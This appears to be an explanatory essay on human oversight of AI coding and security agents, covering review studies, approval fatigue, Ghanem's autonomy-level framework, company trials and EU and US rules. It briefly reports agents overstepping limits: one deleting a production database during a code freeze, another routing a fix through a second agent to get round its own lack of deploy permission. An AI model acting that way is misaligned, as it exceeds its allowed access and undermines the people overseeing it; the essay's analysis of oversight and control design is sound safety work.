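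Reviewing everything that AI writes is much harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how well people overseeing coding agents handled silent defects, such as faulty refund logic. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 cases, with the rate rising from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. They did more checking than the study required in 65 of the 71 cases, so most of the failures can't be explained by people merging the code without looking at it.

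Agents also run commands, which even careful code reviewers may approve without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 130 of 203 developers (64%) often approved at least one type of agent action this way. Their code-review habits made no difference, and they tended to check actions least closely where they gave agents the most autonomy. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) adds that an agent may execute something other than what the person approved, so an approval has to apply to one exact version of the change or command.

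According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. A new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, where it comments but people decide, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton says the reviewing agents don't share blind spots because each has a narrow task. Separate tasks do make the agents look for different problems, but agents running on the same model may still fail to recognise the same flaw.

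Many organisations use AI review with less structure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

A deterministic gate applies the same checks however many changes it handles. It can reject every database query that joins a visitor's text onto a command, but it can't reject a missing permission check unless somebody has written a test for that permission. Somebody also has to define which changes a person must review. At the web-hosting company Vercel, changes to more than a hundred files or to protected parts of the code always go to a person. A language model sorts the rest into high and low risk.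 Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the model rates 92% of security changes as high risk. The other 8% could merge without human review unless one of the fixed rules sends them to a person, so the design is only partly deterministic.

A few programmers have stopped reading code. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes starting from the rule "I will not read a line of this code" and relying on tests, guardrails and monitoring. This can work when failures are visible and easy to undo. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, an agent deleted a live production database although its users had declared a code freeze. A snapshot made it possible to recover the data, but it would not have helped if the agent had published the database instead.

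### Ghanem's framework

Each of the five designs applies a single oversight arrangement to a whole stage of work. Ghanem's July 2026 framework instead sets a maximum level of autonomy for each type of action, so the same AI system could fuzz a program unsupervised but would need permission to attack a live server.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | May supply information | Perform the action |
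| 1: advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| 2: approved autonomy | Prepares the action and executes it once approved | Approve each action, after forming their own judgement |
| 3: bounded autonomy | Acts within limits set in advance | Veto or halt actions as they happen, and audit a sample afterwards |
| 4: full autonomy | Acts alone | Hear about it afterwards, if at all |

Ghanem thinks most arguments over "human oversight" confuse levels 2 and 3. Someone who approves every action and someone who sets limits in advance are both overseeing the system, but they need different skills and different amounts of time.

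The framework therefore divides oversight among three roles. An operator performs or approves individual actions, and counts as oversight only if they have the skill, information and time to judge those actions. A supervisor sets the limits for level 3, watches the system and can stop it. An accountable owner controls the specification, decides which actions may reach levels 3 and 4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome at every level. The owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, which would be hard to arrange in a company with only a few engineers.

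Five criteria determine the level:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo the action, and how fast. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
- Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent reviewer needs.
- Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the AI taking the action. A deterministic tool or a proof scores highest. Another model counts only if measurement shows that it doesn't tend to fail on the same cases.
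- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the models, their training data or the checks themselves.

Level 4 requires that an action have low consequence and low exposure, that it can be reversed quickly and automatically, and that a strong independent check exists. Level 3 covers actions that fail only one of those conditions, as well as urgent actions that can be either reversed or verified. Level 2 is for serious or irreversible actions that leave time for an informed review. AI may only advise when the independent check is weak and either the consequence or the exposure is high.

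People always make certain decisions, including whether to change the specification or the limits, retrain or replace a model, switch off a control, or sign off on an incident.

The rules leave a lot to judgement. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for "high" and "low", and a single action can meet the conditions for more than one level, so two companies could both follow the framework and still treat the same change differently.

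### Fuzzing, login code and patches

Fuzzing a copy of a program in an isolated environment qualifies for level 4 once somebody has verified the isolation. A mistake only wastes computing time, the team can delete the copy and start again, and a crash is evidence that doesn't depend on a model's assessment. The findings then wait for triage. Sending them to a project's maintainers is a separate action with a different score, because volunteers can't get back the hours they spend on a bad report.

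Generating and running attacks against an isolated replica is limited to level 3, with network access blocked and a person able to stop the process. Attacking a live system needs explicit approval for each target.

Suppose an AI agent changes a website's login code so that users can stay logged in for a month. A mistake could let strangers into people's accounts, and attackers control much of what the login page receives. The team can reverse the change in minutes but can't recover stolen messages, so the reversibility score should reflect the damage as well as the code. The team usually has time for a review. Ghanem sets a maximum of level 2 for merging such a change and asks the reviewer to form a judgement before reading the AI's explanation. A model from a different family can also review the change.

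A strict reading of the criteria could put this change at level 1. Tests can confirm that the site rejects a wrong password, but they can't determine whether a stolen phone should stay logged in after the user changes the password. If nobody has decided that, the independent check is weak and the stakes are high. At either level, a person has to judge the change. The accountable owner should decide what happens to the stolen phone's login, because that decision changes the specification.

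For code that handles login, permissions or payments, SRLabs advises teams to write down what must always be true, add at least one test of something the software should refuse, and find a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. Ghanem would also measure the reviewer's performance. If a model has a known error rate and the reviewer never overrides it, the approvals provide little assurance.

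For an AI-written patch, Ghanem allows level 3 if a deterministic test suite exists and the release can roll back automatically. The patch goes first to a small group of users or machines (a canary group), and something other than a similar model confirms that the flaw is fixed. Without the tests and the rollback, a person has to approve the release.

The weak point is the rollback trigger. A patch that crashes the program will show up quickly in the canary group, but if a patch blocks only the known attack, everything looks normal while the flaw stays open. Current AI patches often fail this way. A rollback also restores the original vulnerability.

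Level 3 therefore suits a company patching its own servers better than an open-source project publishing a patch for others to install. The company can replace a bad patch everywhere within the hour, but the project can't force anyone to update, and attackers can use its patch to find the flaw. If attackers are already using the flaw, though, waiting for a reviewer leaves systems exposed for longer, and a tested but imperfect patch may be the better choice.

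### Predictions that could prove the framework wrong

The framework is an argument that nobody has tested as a whole. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, but it states four hypotheses and what would refute each.

| Hypothesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A writer and an AI checker with the same origins fail on the same security flaws more often than chance would predict | Their failures look statistically independent across types of flaw |
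| Measured overlap in data, model lineage and training predicts shared failures better than the vendor's name does | The vendor's name explains most of the variation |
| People are less independent of the AI if they see its verdict before recording their own | The order makes no measurable difference |
| At high volume, auditing a sample of actions within set limits catches more errors than approving every action | People who approve every action keep their catch rate as the volume rises |

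The last hypothesis matters most to a team with more changes than it can read. The largest relevant experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work with an agent and asked them to approve or reject its commands. Partway through, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which normally approves or blocks commands in place of a person, blocked the dangerous command in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%).

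Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. This drop is consistent with the hypothesis, but the experiment compared people with a classifier and didn't test auditing a sample. It also used commands, which are much shorter than code changes, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked.

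A falling catch rate isn't enough to make sampling better. Let *a* be the share of harmful actions that people catch when they approve everything, *s* the share of harmful actions that end up in the sample, and *c* the share of those that the auditor catches. Sampling catches more when

*s* × *c* > *a*

Suppose *a* has fallen to 5%. If the auditor reads a random tenth of the actions, *s* is 10%, so *c* has to exceed 50%. The testers managed only 17% even when fresh. If the auditor instead reads a tenth chosen by risk score, and it contains 60% of the harmful actions, *c* has to exceed only about 8%. On these numbers, a random sample would probably catch fewer harmful actions than having a person approve every action, while a sample chosen by risk could catch more.

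An audit also happens after the action. It can lead to a repair if the action is reversible, and it helps a team estimate what its automatic checks miss, but it can't prevent a leak. The limits on what the AI may do therefore matter as much as the audited sample.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling. It contrasts a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and finds that sending every action can be less safe than sending fewer, because tired reviewers start approving by habit. No real reviewers took part, so the result depends on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire.

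Limits set in advance also have problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group wrote four rules in advance, each setting whether the assistant could do something, such as spend money, always, only with permission or never. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions.

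People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so the rules rarely settled a decision without them. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Some of these were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and 18 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. The study is a poor guide to professional supervisors, but it shows that a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules amounts to level 2.

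### Trials at companies

Vercel tried its risk-based design on a large codebase where people had previously approved every change. Over half of those approvals had no comment. During the trial, the team reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. The difference is too small to mean much, and engineers could ask for a review, so they may have done so for the changes they were less sure about.

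Human review of risky changes seems to have improved. Reviewers went from reviewing 13 changes a week to about five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, the share of risky changes that people approved with hardly any scrutiny fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. Only one change caused an incident in the trial, and a person had approved it after the model rated it high risk.

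Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI now approves over 19% of code changes at the company, which makes customer-service software. In a pilot of just over 100 such changes, none were reversed, but the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 3%. The AI reviewer does not approve large changes, so the ones it approves should already be safer than average.

Both companies counted how many changes were reversed, which is a poor measure of security. The trials are good evidence that small visual and text changes can go without human approval. Searching the unreviewed changes for vulnerabilities would have been a more useful test here, but neither company reports doing so.

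### Whether people should do the verifying

The simple rule that AI finds and writes while people verify works reasonably well for triaging vulnerability reports but badly for fuzzing, where a person who approved each test input would add nothing. The rule also assumes that people verify better than the available alternatives.

Critics of the rule can argue that people are the least reliable safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped six more dangerous commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 it allowed. So the testers were a weak check, and weakest on the commands the classifier missed, although six cases are very few. Intercom's argument, that people had approved all the product changes that caused past outages, is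 poorer. If every change needed a person's approval at the time, that would be true however good the reviewers were.

Another objection is that verification capacity is scarce, and a rule that sends everything to people uses it badly. In Kerner's survey, 45% of respondents named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) writes that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase reversals or incidents, though a team could meet that aim and still let vulnerabilities build up.

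These objections are to having people inspect every item. Ghanem replies that people still have three duties, none of which requires approving individual actions. The first is to decide what the software should do, because every automatic check compares a program with some stated requirement and can't establish that the requirement is right. Claude Code's users seem to take such decisions more seriously than approving commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command, though part of the difference may be that plans deserve rejection more often.

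People are also responsible for the result, which gives them a reason to fund testing and refuse a risky release but doesn't make them better at spotting a missing check. Ghanem accepts that a jurisdiction could assign responsibility differently, so this part of the reply depends on current law and practice.

Last, people can stop the system. If an attacker has corrupted a model, every check that uses the model is suspect, so the power to halt has to come from outside it. A deterministic monitor can trigger the halt, but a person has to choose its thresholds. Clinton describes a case at Anthropic that involved no attacker. An agent that investigated incidents had no permission to change code, so it asked another agent over Slack to deploy a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Anthropic concluded that it should restrict what agents can access and do, including which other agents they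 can reach, rather than rely on the instructions they are given.

Stopping a system works only if someone notices the danger, which is more likely with an unauthorised deployment than with a missing permission check.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, intervene and halt them. As Ghanem notes, it also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act puts duties on companies that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*.

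Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. Euronews (2025) cites analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, and itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists others, including biometrics and critical infrastructure. Writing ordinary software isn't one of the listed uses, so a shop that has an AI agent build its website has no duty under these rules to have a person read the code. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the oversight duty concerns the people who supervise its rankings, whether an AI agent or a programmer wrote the tool.

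The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a US Department of Defense instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-written code as unverified input and holds developers fully accountable for it. All such code must go through review and security testing similar to that for handwritten code. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to a function critical to security or safety, as Ghanem recommends for login code.
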